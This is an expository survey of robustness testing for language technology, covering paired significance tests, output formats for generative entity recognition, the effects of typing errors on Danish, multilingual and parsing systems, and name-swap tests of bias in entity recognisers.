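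Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired right-or-wrong data with fewer than 100 examples. Bowyer and colleagues had recommended a Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's simulations the Bonett–Price interval did better in the worst cases and was much faster to compute. Both papers advise against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, because its intervals are too narrow on small samples. F1 needs a different method because it isn't a simple average. Bowyer and colleagues estimate the probabilities of correct finds, false finds and misses, and derive a range for F1 from those.

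A paired test checks whether the true drop could plausibly be zero. For right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test is standard. It uses only the b + c answers that changed. If the edit did no net harm, each change is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The table uses the "mid-p" version that Arawjo recommends, with 100 examples.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop | U | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
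| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 0.065 |
| 18 | 12 | 6 | 30 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |

The first three rows have the same drop, but only the first has a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Noise between runs adds changes in both directions, so it moves a result down the table and can hide a real loss. For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, paired tests can use the size of each difference. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) compares each altered condition with the baseline in a paired t-test and also reports an effect size, the average difference relative to its spread.

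Testing many perturbations also increases the chance of false positives. Otmakhova and colleagues tried 17 modifications on eight models, which makes 136 comparisons for each classification task. Even if no modification had any effect, about seven comparisons would be significant at a threshold of 0.05. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. DaCy's results tables use this correction. They show the average score with its standard deviation in brackets, and a star marks differences from the baseline that are significant at the corrected threshold.

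The protection makes it harder to detect a loss of accuracy in small samples. If a model is tested on 100 examples and gains no correct answers, it has to lose five for McNemar's test to give a p-value below 0.05. For 136 tests the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00037, and the model has to lose 12. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests use the same examples, because their results then tend to be correlated. Arawjo prefers a procedure by Romano and Wolf that takes this into account, but only for 30 examples or more. A tester can also choose a few perturbations in advance and run each on more examples.

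### When the model writes out its answer

A recogniser such as BERT assigns a label to each token, so its output lines up with the text. A large language model writes its answer as text, so the tester has to specify a format and convert the answer back into labels, and either step can lower the score.

In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) trained eight open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters to output names in five formats. They used two datasets of ordinary, or flat, names and two of nested names, where one name can contain another, as "University of Paris" contains "Paris". The table shows how the names in "Jane Doe visited Paris." would appear in each format, and the average F1 across the eight models.

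| Format | Answer | Flat | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline brackets | `[Jane Doe PERSON] visited [Paris LOCATION].` | 91.91 | 82.85 |
| Inline XML | `<person>Jane Doe</person> visited <location>Paris</location>.` | 91.71 | 82.67 |
| Names grouped by type | `{"PERSON": ["Jane Doe"], "LOCATION": ["Paris"]}` | 90.78 | 81.69 |
| Names with occurrence number | `{"text": "Paris", "label": "LOCATION", "occurrence_index": 1}` and so on | 91.17 | 80.07 |
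| Names with character offsets | `{"text": "Paris", "label": "LOCATION", "start": 17, "end": 22}` and so on | 53.91 | 34.53 |

These are single runs, so the differences of about a point between the first four formats on flat data may be chance. The collapse with character offsets occurred in all eight models, so it is not chance. Zhan and colleagues attribute it to the arithmetic, since a language model produces text in subwords and is poorly suited to working out exact character positions. The same models could find the names, as their scores in the other formats show.

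If the output format requires counting, an edit to the text can make the counting task different as well as the language, which confounds a perturbation test. For example, a typing error that turns "Jane Doe visited Paris." into "Jane Doe vissited Paris." moves the character offsets of "Paris" from 17 and 22 to 18 and 23. A model that recognises the city but writes 17 and 22 gets no credit, and the error is wrongly attributed to its handling of misspelt text.

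Offset errors can also hide part of a loss or exaggerate it. Suppose an edit lowers a model's F1 for finding names from 92 to 82, and the model writes the right offsets for 59% of the names it finds, both before and after the edit. The measured F1 falls from about 54 to 48, so a 10-point loss looks like a 6-point loss. If the edit also lowers the share of correct offsets to 50%, the measured F1 falls to 41, and the same loss looks like a 13-point loss.

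Taggers and parsers built on language models have the same difficulty. If the prompt asks for a bare list of tags, the model must produce exactly one tag per token, and one omission misaligns the tags after it. Asking for each token followed by its tag avoids this. For a parse, the prompt can number the tokens so that the model can copy the head's number without counting.

Formats that return names as strings avoid counting but depend on exact copying. In "Jane Doe visited Psris", the gold string is "Psris", but a model may correct the error as it copies and answer "Paris". Under exact matching, "Paris" counts as a wrong find and "Psris" as a miss, so even with "Jane Doe" correct, F1 is 1/2. The model is penalized for recognizing the typo, while a less capable model that copied "Psris" would score 1. Otmakhova and colleagues' prompt asks for entity strings, so this could affect their scores,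 but the effect can't have been large in their spelling tests, where U averaged 6.4 over the five prompted models.

One way to score edited names is to accept any answer within one letter of the gold string, but that also accepts "Iran" for "Iraq". In a perturbation test, the tester knows both versions of every edited name, so a better rule is to accept only those two, such as "Paris" and "Psris". Strings alone also don't show which mention an answer refers to. In "Jordan flew to Jordan.", the answer needs an occurrence number or the inline format's brackets to distinguish the person from the country.

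The copying problem also arises in the inline formats, because the model rewrites the whole sentence. If it changes "vissited" to "visited", every later character in its copy is one place earlier than in the input. The scorer should align the copy with the input before it extracts the names, as the parsing competition's rules align two tokenisations by their characters.

The scorer can't read some answers. For instance, adding a quotation mark to the text may lead the model to write invalid JSON, from which the scorer can't extract any names. This is a failure for a user whose software expects JSON, but it isn't evidence that the model failed to recognise the names. Reporting the number of unreadable answers for the clean and perturbed sets separates these formatting failures from recognition failures.

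The size of a perturbation's effect can depend on the answer format. *Prompt PerturbAItions* limited models to single-subword answers in its main experiments. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. Running a test in two formats is an easy way to check for this. If the loss appears in only one of them, the format is at least partly the cause.

Free-form answers are harder to score automatically, so many researchers use another language model as the judge. This adds a source of bias. If the judge gives lower scores because of some feature of the answers to misspelt prompts, such as their length, the results will show a loss that human raters would not find. This can happen even when the judge and human raters agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false positives were most common when standard agreement scores were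 between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect.

Arawjo's correction uses prediction-powered inference. People score a random sample of the answers, and the method adds the average difference between their scores and the judge's to the judge's average for the whole set. If the judge passes 78% of all the answers, and in the sample people pass 84% where the judge passes 79%, the corrected figure is 83%. In a perturbation test, the sample has to include answers to both the clean and the altered texts so that the tester can estimate the judge's bias for each. Arawjo's software gives no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

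## How much do typing and spelling errors hurt?

Typing errors are a natural test for systems that label tokens, because a wrong letter inside a word usually leaves every gold label correct. Many of the detailed experiments on taggers, parsers and entity recognisers date from 2021 to 2023, so their scores describe older systems. The experiments are still useful for understanding how typing errors hurt performance, because the researchers varied the position and number of errors.

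### Danish text with wrong keys and missing letters

Danish has few labelled test sets. Enevoldsen, Hansen and Nielbo (2021) argued in *DaCy* that altered copies of an existing test set can give a more realistic and detailed estimate of how well a system works. They altered the test set of DaNE, the Danish treebank with entity labels, and compared their three DaCy models with other Danish systems, including Stanza, Flair and Polyglot, scoring entity recognition, tagging and parsing separately. They also replaced people's names, which the next section covers.

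Two of their alterations concern spelling. One introduces keystroke errors, and the other writes the Danish letters æ, ø and å as ae, oe and aa, so that "på" (on) becomes "paa". The second imitates real writers, who often use other vowels when their keyboard lacks these letters, according to *DaN+* (Plank, Jensen and van der Goot, 2021), a Danish dataset with corrected spellings. It makes words longer, so it shifts character offsets but not token numbers.

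In the 2021 study, spelling variations lowered every system's scores on all three tasks, and even replacing æ, ø and å with ae, oe and aa caused a notable loss. Larger models were generally more robust, and the largest DaCy model did best. However, according to DaCy's documentation, the small DaCy model was more robust to spelling errors than two larger recognisers, NERDA and a Danish BERT. Only the largest DaCy model consistently beat Stanza and Flair, which use an older kind of neural network.

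The Centre for Humanities Computing's *Named Entity Recognition*, a page of later results from the DaCy project, gives only entity recognition figures for newer versions of some of these systems. The table shows entity F1 for seven of the nine systems.

| System | Original text | Older spelling | Wrong spacing | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandinavian recogniser (NbAiLab) | 86.3 | 81.9 | 78.8 | 73.3 |
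| DaCy large | 85.4 | 86.0 | 69.7 | 59.7 |
| DaCy medium | 84.9 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| DaCy small | 82.7 | 51.7 | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| spaCy transformer | 79.0 | 75.1 | 58.9 | 41.2 |
| spaCy large | 74.6 | 47.0 | 51.1 | 44.9 |
| spaCy small | 64.4 | 31.9 | 46.6 | 49.6 |

"Older spelling" combines the spellings ae, oe and aa with capitalized nouns. "Wrong spacing" adds or removes spaces. "Spelling errors" combines keystroke errors with swaps of neighbouring letters and neighbouring words, so it covers more than spelling.

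The spelling errors lowered these systems' scores by 13 to 38 points. The losses are large partly because entity-level F1 gives credit only when a system finds the whole name, and at a 5% error rate a name as long as "Peter Schmeichel" is more likely than not to contain an error, even before counting swapped letters.

Robustness to one kind of change did not carry over to another. DaCy large lost nothing under the older spelling, but under spelling errors it fell from 85.4 to 59.7 and scored below the medium and small models. This seems to conflict with the abstract of the 2021 paper, which describes DaCy large as especially robust to spelling errors. The model version and the mixture of errors both differ, and either could explain the discrepancy. Spelling errors also changed the ranking of the spaCy models. The transformer model scored 14.6 points above the small one on the original text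 but 8.4 points below it under spelling errors.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the page's figures. First, da-ner-base, a recogniser left out of the table above, scored 70.7 on the original text and 78.7 on the older spelling, although unfamiliar spelling should not make names easier to find. It has no score for DaNE's "miscellaneous" type, so the original-text column probably counts that type while the altered columns leave it out. If so, the true losses are somewhat larger than those in the table. Second, the page gives the rate for every alteration as 5% of the places where it is possible. Changing one noun in 20 and one æ, ø or å in 20 could hardly lower DaCy small's score by 31 points, so the rate for the older spelling was probably higher.

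Results on spacing errors are harder to interpret. The Centre gave each system raw text, and a missing space can join a name to the next word, so a system that labels whole words cannot mark the name exactly. But such errors do occur in practice. In *DaN+*, the annotators corrected "istedet" to "i stedet" (instead) and "ar bej der" to "arbejder" (works).

### How a tagger's mistakes reach the parser

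Many parsers take both words and part-of-speech tags as input. If a typing error causes a tagging error, the parser receives a misspelt word and a wrong tag. Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023), in *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, measured the effect of each.

The study used 14 Universal Dependencies treebanks in languages with the Latin alphabet, from Afrikaans to Turkish. A program misspelt words by dropping a letter, adding one, swapping two neighbouring letters, or replacing a letter with a neighbour on that language's keyboard. It altered each word at most once, and only content words such as nouns and verbs, because a typing error can make a short word like "of" unrecognisable. The number of tokens stayed the same, so the gold heads needed no correction, although an error could occasionally produce a different real word.

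The researchers raised the share of misspelt content words from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. At each level they made ten altered test sets and averaged the scores. They trained the parsers and taggers only on clean text.

The table gives results for their graph-based parser, averaged over the treebanks. The parser scores possible links between words and then picks the best tree. The middle columns give LAS.

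| Misspelt content words | Parser, words only | Parser with tags from the misspelt text | Parser with tags from the clean text | Tagger accuracy on misspelt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.35 | 77.44 | 77.44 | 89.76 |
| 10% | 78.59 | 75.69 | 76.91 | 88.56 |
| 30% | 76.99 | 72.22 | 75.88 | 86.17 |
| 50% | 75.27 | 68.63 | 74.94 | 83.71 |
| 100% | 70.59 | 59.23 | 72.45 | 77.30 |

When every content word was misspelt, the parser that took only words as input lost 8.8 points, while the parser that also took tags lost 18.2.

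The column with tags from the clean text separates the effect of the misspelt words on the parser from the effect of the tagger's additional mistakes. Here the parser reads misspelt words, but its tags come from a tagger that saw the correct spelling, as if typing errors could not mislead the tagger. At 100%, this parser lost 5.0 points from the misspelt words alone. The remaining 13.2 of the 18.2 points came from the tagger's additional mistakes, because nothing else differed between the two conditions.

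The tagger's accuracy fell by 12.5 points over the same range, so each extra point of tagging error lowered the parser's LAS by about one point. The two losses were also close at the lower levels. At 50%, tagging accuracy had fallen by 6.1 points, and the tagging errors lowered LAS by 6.3.

A single wrong tag can make the parser assign several wrong heads. For example, the tagger may label a misspelt verb as a noun, and the parser then misplaces the words that depend on it. The researchers trained the parsers with gold tags, which probably made them rely more on the tags because they had no tagging errors to learn from.

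Accurate part-of-speech tags can also reduce the harm from misspellings. When more than half of the content words were misspelt, the parser with tags from the clean text did better than the parser with no tags, although it had been 1.9 points behind before any words were misspelt. Knowing that a word is a verb helps more when a misspelling hides which word it is.

The effect varied by kind of parser. The table shows how many points of LAS each one lost between 0% and 100%.

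| Parser | Words only | Tags from misspelt text | Tags from clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | 8.8 | 18.2 | 5.0 |
| Transition-based | 8.6 | 13.2 | 3.2 |
| Sequence-labelling | 15.4 | 16.7 | 4.6 |

The transition-based parser reads from left to right, choosing a head for each word as it goes. The sequence-labelling parser gives each word a label that encodes part of the tree, and a program rebuilds the tree from the labels. This parser has no separate component for choosing heads, and it lost far more than the others when it saw only words. Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares conclude that such components protect a parser better than tags do. Tags from misspelt text made little difference to the sequence-labelling parser, and finer, language-specific tags improved its score by about two points at every level.

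The low end of the scale is closer to ordinary typing. With one content word in ten misspelt, the graph-based parser lost 0.8 points without tags and 1.8 with them, and the tagger lost 1.2. The researchers left out models like BERT to compare parsing methods rather than language models, so the figures do not apply directly to parsers built on such models.

### Errors in names and errors around them

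For entity recognition, it matters whether an error falls inside a name or in the words around it. *SemEval-2023 Task 2* (Fetahu, Kar and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test of this, a competition that attracted 47 teams. Systems had to find names in Wikipedia sentences and sort them into 33 types, such as artist, politician, car manufacturer and disease. The organisers removed capitals and punctuation to make the task harder. In seven languages (English, Chinese, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish), they also added simulated errors to 30% of the test sentences.

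Fetahu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MultiCoNER v2*, the paper on the dataset, give the recipe. For languages other than Chinese, the program picks between one and four words in a sentence, on average about two, and alters each in one of six ways:

| Error | Probability |
|---|---|
| Replace a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard | 0.2 |
| Replace a letter with one that looks similar | 0.2 |
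| Skip a letter | 0.2 |
| Repeat a letter | 0.2 |
| Add a neighbouring letter from the keyboard | 0.1 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 0.1 |

The program is set to choose a word inside a name 80% of the time. In Chinese text, it replaces whole characters with ones that look or sound similar.

Across all teams and languages, the F1 score was about 10 points lower on the altered sentences than on the clean ones. It was 11.1 points lower where the errors fell inside names and 4.3 points lower where they fell elsewhere. These scores are macro-averaged, so each of the 33 types counts equally, however rare it is.

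The two groups contain different sentences, so the comparison is not exact. In Italian, one team scored 78.87 on sentences with errors outside names and 77.45 on clean sentences. Errors are unlikely to have helped, so the sentences with errors were probably easier to begin with. Fetahu, Chen and colleagues ran a more exact comparison with a baseline system built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. They altered every sentence in the test set twice, once only inside names and once only outside them. Averaged over eight languages, the baseline's F1 was 52 with errors outside names and 44 with errors inside them. Errors inside names hurt more in all eight languages.

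They also raised the share of altered sentences step by step and report a correlation of −0.998 between that share and the score. The correlation adds little, because the score on a mixed set has to drop steadily as the share of harder sentences grows. The size of the drop is more informative. With half the sentences altered, the score dropped by 4% to 5.5% in most languages and by 9% in Chinese, which implies losses about twice as large on the altered sentences.

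Individual systems differed a great deal. The table gives F1 for four of the 34 teams in the English track.

| Team | Clean sentences | Errors outside names | Errors inside names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMO-NLP | 88.13 | 86.30 | 79.07 |
| PAI | 86.16 | 84.74 | 63.23 |
| Samsung Research China | 85.36 | 83.74 | 77.33 |
| BizNER | 72.12 | 69.65 | 66.32 |

PAI came second on clean sentences but eleventh on sentences with misspelt names. Its system looked names up by string matching in a knowledge base built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so "Sony xperia" finds an entry but "somy xpria", one of the organisers' examples, does not. The team found that the knowledge base helped on clean text but not on altered text. DAMO-NLP also used outside knowledge, including paragraphs from Wikipedia, and lost only 9 points on misspelt names, so outside knowledge does not have to make a system this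 fragile.

Scores fell most in Chinese, where one team's F1 was 48 points lower on altered sentences than on clean ones. Chinese names often have only a few characters, so one wrong character changes a larger part of the name than one wrong letter does in English. NetEase.AI, the winning team for Chinese, first ran the input through a model that corrects spelling. The team's F1 was 88.47 on clean sentences and 69.05 on altered ones. The runner-up, DAMO-NLP, went from 82.91 to 54.32.

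Some of the loss on misspelt names may be unavoidable. The gold type of a name comes from Wikidata, which records what the person or thing is. In a short sentence with no capitals, a reader often has to recognise a politician's name to know that it belongs to a politician. If the misspelling makes the name unrecognisable, or turns it into another plausible name, the reader can still tell that it is a person but not which type. A recogniser that then gets the type wrong is marked wrong, even though the misspelling removed the evidence. A test with only three or four broad types would have less of this problem.

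### Letters, subwords and architecture

For most language models, one wrong letter can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar subwords. Character-based models such as CANINE process individual characters, so the same error changes only one unit of their input. This suggests that they should cope better with typing errors.

The parsing results offer limited support for the idea that letter-based representations protect against misspellings. Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares gave their parsers two representations of each word, one learned for the whole word and one built from its letters. They also hid some characters at random during training, a common way to prepare a model for misspellings. At the highest error level, where the parsers had to depend mostly on letters, the graph-based parser still scored 70.59, but it had lost 8.8 points despite both precautions. Earlier work they cite also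 found that letter-based representations are fragile in practice.

Comparing finished models cannot settle the matter, because models that split text differently usually differ in other ways too. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) tested nine multilingual models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model further on the task being tested, then compared its scores on clean and misspelt test sets. For entity recognition, five of the nine gave these results, averaged over the languages each model supports.

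| Model | Clean F1 | Misspelt F1 | Loss in points | Loss as a share of clean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 90.2 | 86.3 | 3.9 | 4.3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 88.2 | 84.8 | 3.4 | 3.9% |
| mT5, largest version | 45.2 | 43.3 | 1.9 | 4.3% |
| Falcon | 50.7 | 46.0 | 4.7 | 9.3% |
| BLOOM | 58.1 | 49.8 | 8.3 | 14.3% |

The researchers conclude that the mT5 models are the most robust. The natural language inference results support this better than the entity recognition results do. On natural language inference, the largest mT5 model had both the highest clean accuracy (87.3%) and the smallest loss (4.4 points). On entity recognition, mT5 also lost the fewest points, but it started from a much lower score. It lost the same share of its clean score as mBERT, a model about 70 times smaller, and mBERT scored almost twice as high on misspelt text as mT5 did on clean text.

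BLOOM and Falcon are the weakest by either measure of loss. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that this is because these models learn to predict the next piece of text, while BERT and its relatives learn to fill gaps using the words on both sides. This explanation is plausible for names. In "Psris welcomed Jane Doe.", a model that reads only from left to right must process "Psris" without any other words, while one that reads in both directions can use "welcomed". But BLOOM and Falcon also split text differently from the others and were trained on different amounts of it, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

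Training on misspelt text narrowed the gap between BLOOM's clean and misspelt scores in English from 6.1 to 3.4 points. Only 0.5 points of that reduction came from a higher score on misspelt text, and the other 2.2 came from a lower score on clean text.

Newer language models appear to lose less on mild misspelling. In the spelling tests by Otmakhova and colleagues, U for entity recognition averaged 6.4, so sentence-level F1 fell by at most 6.4 points on average. Those edits were small, however, so this result is not comparable with the Danish tests, where the text was heavily damaged.

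### Typos that people really made

All the errors so far came from a program that picked letters at random. Real writers make other kinds of mistakes, such as spelling a word as it sounds, and they make some far more often than others. To collect real errors, researchers have turned to Wikipedia, which stores every earlier version of its articles.

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues inspected 320,000 pages and compared the words that editors had removed with those they had added. They kept pairs that differ by a single character, contain no special characters and have at least two characters in each word. This gave them between 3,300 and 15,000 typos in each of six languages. To make a misspelt test set, they replaced some of the words that appear in this list with their recorded misspellings. Each replacement swaps one word for one word, so the method would also keep token labels in place.

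The average loss depended strongly on the task:

| Task | Loss, lowest to highest among the nine models | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4.4 to 6.5 points | Wikipedia edits |
| Entity recognition | 1.9 to 8.3 points | random keystroke errors |
| Intent classification (what a user's request is for) | 0.3 to 0.9 points | Wikipedia edits |

The researchers had to use artificial errors for entity recognition. The sentences in this task are short and consist largely of names, and the Wikipedia edits contained too few misspelt names to supply enough real errors. Such misspellings may be rare there because Wikipedia writers often copy names from other pages, whereas someone typing a search query has to spell the name unaided.

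The results do not show that inference is inherently more sensitive to misspelling than the other tasks, although the researchers draw that conclusion. The English inference items averaged 3.8 errors each, compared with 1.3 for the intent requests and 0.8 for the entity sentences. The intent classifiers were also right about 98% to 99% of the time on clean text, which suggests that the requests were easy enough to classify correctly despite a wrong letter.

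Real typos can also distort comparisons between languages. The models' scores generally fell most in English. On the inference task, for example, mBERT lost 10.6 points in English and 5.7 in German. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the 4,475 errors inserted into verbs in the English test set, about twice as many as in Spanish, German or French. The larger drop in English may therefore reflect which typos the list happened to contain rather than how the models handle English.

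Not every small correction on Wikipedia fixes a typo. One of the researchers' German examples replaces "hören" (to hear) with "hörten" (heard), a correctly spelt past tense, so the editor may have been changing the tense. This hardly matters for intent classification, since the request is still about an album, but the old label would be wrong for a tagger that has to distinguish an infinitive from a past tense.

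Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used whole edited passages instead of single words. They worked with reading comprehension datasets, in which a system answers questions about a passage, here taken from Wikipedia. They replaced a passage with its next version in the article's history, and kept the new version only if it still contained the reference answers to at least one question.

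For BERT and related models on SQuAD, a standard benchmark, F1 fell only slightly, by at most 1.5% of its original value over all questions and 3.1% on questions that have an answer in the passage. The edits that caused errors did not clearly differ in kind from those that did not. Some edits that improved the text caused errors, and vandalism sometimes helped a model find the right answer. The location of the edit mattered more. Among the answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in only 34.5% of the cases where a model went wrong, compared with 71.5% of the cases where every model stayed right.

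This agrees with the competition results, in which errors inside names did more harm than errors around them. In both cases, the damage depends on whether the change affects the words that determine the answer, so the rate of random errors across the whole text poorly predicts the loss in performance.

Wu and colleagues report that large language models also fail on some of the passages that mislead the older models. They chose those passages because the older models had failed on them, so the result shows that the weaknesses overlap, but it does not show how often a current model would fail on an ordinary edit.

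Losses were small with the Wikipedia edits and large in the Danish tests, but this does not prove that artificial errors exaggerate the problem. The tasks differ, and most of the Wikipedia edits were not errors. Many corrected the text or added detail, and a single edit may have changed only a small part of a long passage.

### Choosing between artificial and real errors

The main advantage of artificial errors is control. A tester can set the rate, put errors only inside names or only outside them, and alter the same sentence at ten different strengths. Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares needed that control to separate the tagger's mistakes from the parser's. The labels are also known in advance, as long as the program leaves the tokens in place. A Wikipedia edit that rewrites half a sentence comes with no gold tags or heads, so a tester would have to pay people to supply them. Reading comprehension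 doesn't need this extra annotation because a program can check whether the answer still appears in the passage.

Results from artificial errors depend on a distribution that the tester invented. A program that picks letters uniformly is as likely to change a given letter in "og" (and) as one in "Schmeichel", though the name is harder to spell. It doesn't reproduce confusions between words that sound alike, so a model that handles random letter changes may still fail on the mistakes that people make. The error rate is also arbitrary. The Danish systems seem fragile when 5% of characters are changed, while the parsers seem fairly robust when one content word in ten is misspelt.

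Some researchers measure the errors people make and then imitate them by rule. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) regard text with genuine errors and human corrections as the ideal test, but they built KaziText to reduce the labour. It estimates how common several types of error are in a real corpus and inserts errors at similar rates. Four of the types, including wrong capitals, misspellings and wrong prefixes or suffixes, never change the division into tokens, so the researchers consider them suitable for testing taggers. Their examples show that a tester still has to check the labels, because replacing "do" with "doing" changes the verb form and replacing "bid" with "forbid" changes the dictionary form.

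*DaLA* (2025) tests whether models can recognise faulty Danish, using rules that imitate common mistakes. One rule swaps the articles "en" and "et", which belong to different genders. Another swaps the pronouns "nogle" and "nogen", which sound alike, and a third takes misspellings from a corpus of the Danish Dictionary. Most of these rules could easily be used to test taggers, since an article with the wrong gender is still an article. The rule for the endings "-ende" and "-ene", which Danes confuse because the "d" is silent, is harder to use. The first ending typically marks an adjective or a verb and the second a noun, so the mistake can give a word the form of another part of speech. As with "hot" and "hit", the tester has to choose whether to label the written word or the intended one.

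## What does replacing the names in a text show?

An entity swap replaces a name with a different one and keeps the rest of the sentence, whereas a typing error damages the name. When "Jane Doe visited Paris." becomes "Anna Berg visited Paris.", the other words still show that the visitor is a person. A recogniser that finds "Jane Doe" but misses "Anna Berg" must have relied on something about the name it found that the other lacks.

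People recognise Paris because they have heard of it, and a system can reasonably rely on familiar names too. This becomes a problem when a text contains names that are new to the system. Testers swap entities for three purposes, and each needs its own replacement names and comparison.

| Purpose | Replacement names | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a system relies on names it has memorised | names absent from its training data | original text against altered text |
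| Measure whether it makes more errors for some groups of people | typical names from each group | one group's names against another's |
| Estimate how it will do on names it has yet to meet | a realistic sample of new names | the score on the new names against the score the user needs |

### Names from different countries

Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, compared names from different countries in the same sentences. They took the English CoNLL-2003 test set and replaced every person's name with a single name, such as "John Smith", using only the new surname where the text gave only a surname. They scored the recogniser, repeated this with 19 other names from the same country, and averaged the 20 scores.

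The names came from lists of popular names in the 15 most populous countries. For the United States, the researchers made a second, "difficult" set of Native American names, African American names, and names that could also be places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown. Every country's names appeared in the same sentences, so differences between countries can't be due to the difficulty of the sentences.

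The table shows token-level scores for people's names. The word-based network is an older design that reads whole words.

| Names | Word-based network, recall | Word-based network, F1 | BERT, recall | BERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 96.5 | 96.7 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| United States, common | 99.6 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| India | 99.5 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Nigeria | 92.2 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 93.8 |
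| United States, difficult | 87.4 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 92.3 |
| Indonesia | 84.6 | 88.7 | 85.8 | 92.0 |
| Vietnam | 78.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 89.8 |

Common American names were easier than the names in the original text, which include both easy and hard ones. The original score is therefore a poor baseline for comparing groups. BERT scored 4.4 points lower on Nigerian names than on the original text, but 5.3 points lower than on common American names.

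Almost all of the loss was in recall. BERT's precision was 98.3 on the original text and 98.0 with Vietnamese names, so it rarely marked anything wrongly even though it missed people. Someone who used it to list the people in an archive would get few wrong entries, but many Vietnamese people would be missing, and the user could not tell this from the list alone.

Individual names had a large effect on the score. The word-based network scored 98.8 with "Jose Mari Andrada", from the Philippines, and 37.9 with the Vietnamese name "My On", whose two parts are also English words. Each country had only 20 names, so leaving out "My On" would raise the network's Vietnamese average from 84.2 to 86.6, which is still the lowest of any country.

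Agarwal and colleagues also replaced the names of places and organisations along with those of people. The word-based network's F1 over all types fell from 91.2 to 80.7 with Indian names, which had been among the easiest when only people's names changed, and to 73.6 with Vietnamese names. BERT's F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and 88.2 with Vietnamese names. Some errors went against strong clues in the sentence. For example, the word-based network labelled the Indian newspaper "Hari Bhoomi" as a person, although the word "newspaper" came just before the name.

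These systems are old, and the pattern may not hold for newer models, which mostly performed better with such names in Otmakhova and colleagues' tests.

### Danish names, Muslim names and initials

Enevoldsen and colleagues applied the same idea to Danish in their tests of DaCy and its competitors. They replaced the names of people in the test set with random Danish names, names of Muslim origin that occur in Denmark, Danish men's names and Danish women's names. For example, "Peter Schmeichel" could become "Anne Østergaard". The random Danish names serve as a control, because any drop in performance on them comes from the replacement itself and not from the group the names belong to.

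Every pipeline except DaCy large did significantly worse at entity recognition with Muslim names. Only Polyglot showed a significant difference by gender. In *Accuracy is not all you need*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Lassen and colleagues describe the same experiment but report that Muslim names made all the models significantly worse. This later account is probably a simplification, since the two papers share some authors and DaCy's documentation also makes an exception for DaCy large.

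Shortening first names did more widespread harm, lowering every system's scores on tagging, parsing and entity recognition. An initial such as "P." in "P. Schmeichel" gives a system much less information than "Peter", whatever group the person belongs to.

The lack of a significant gender effect is weak evidence that there is none. The test set has only 558 names of all types, and perhaps a third are names of people. With so few, the test could easily miss a real difference of two or three points.

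Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss errors that depend on a combination of two. Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of the names of majority men and minority women, but 85% of the names of majority women and minority men. If the four groups are the same size, recall is 90% for men, women, the majority and the minority, so testing each characteristic separately shows no difference.

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not separated Muslim men's names from Muslim women's. Ida Marie Lassen and other researchers at Aarhus University did so in *Epistemic Consequences of Unfair Tools*, which compares the names of majority men, majority women, minority men and minority women in the same Danish dataset. They call a recogniser fair if it is equally likely to recognise names from each group. According to *New study*, the Center for Humanities Computing's announcement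 of the results, only two of the ten models met this criterion. They were DaCy large and ScandiNER, the Scandinavian recogniser that did best on spelling errors.

The reason is unclear. The announcement points out that both fair models were trained only on Danish or closely related languages, while the multilingual models were less fair. But DaCy's documentation attributes DaCy large's robustness to Muslim names to its multilingual pre-training. The two explanations can't both be right unless they refer to different versions of the model. Two fair models are too few to settle the question, and Lassen calls for more work on whether single-language models are less biased.

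### Names chosen to be unfamiliar

*RockNER* replaced the names in OntoNotes, a large English dataset, with unfamiliar ones. A program linked each name to its entry in Wikidata, looked up what kind of thing it was, and chose another of the same kind. Beijing, for example, is listed as a "big city", so Bari could replace it. For people, the program instead combined first, middle and last names from a list. In the original test set, 76% of the words in the names of countries, cities and states had also occurred in such names in the training data, and the replacements reduced this to 17%.

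A separate alteration used BERT to replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the text around the names. The table gives F1 for four of the six recognisers tested.

| System | Original text | New names | New surrounding words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

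Replacing the names reduced the recognisers' performance far more than replacing the surrounding words did. Lin and colleagues, who built the test, concluded that recognisers memorise patterns in names and make little use of context.

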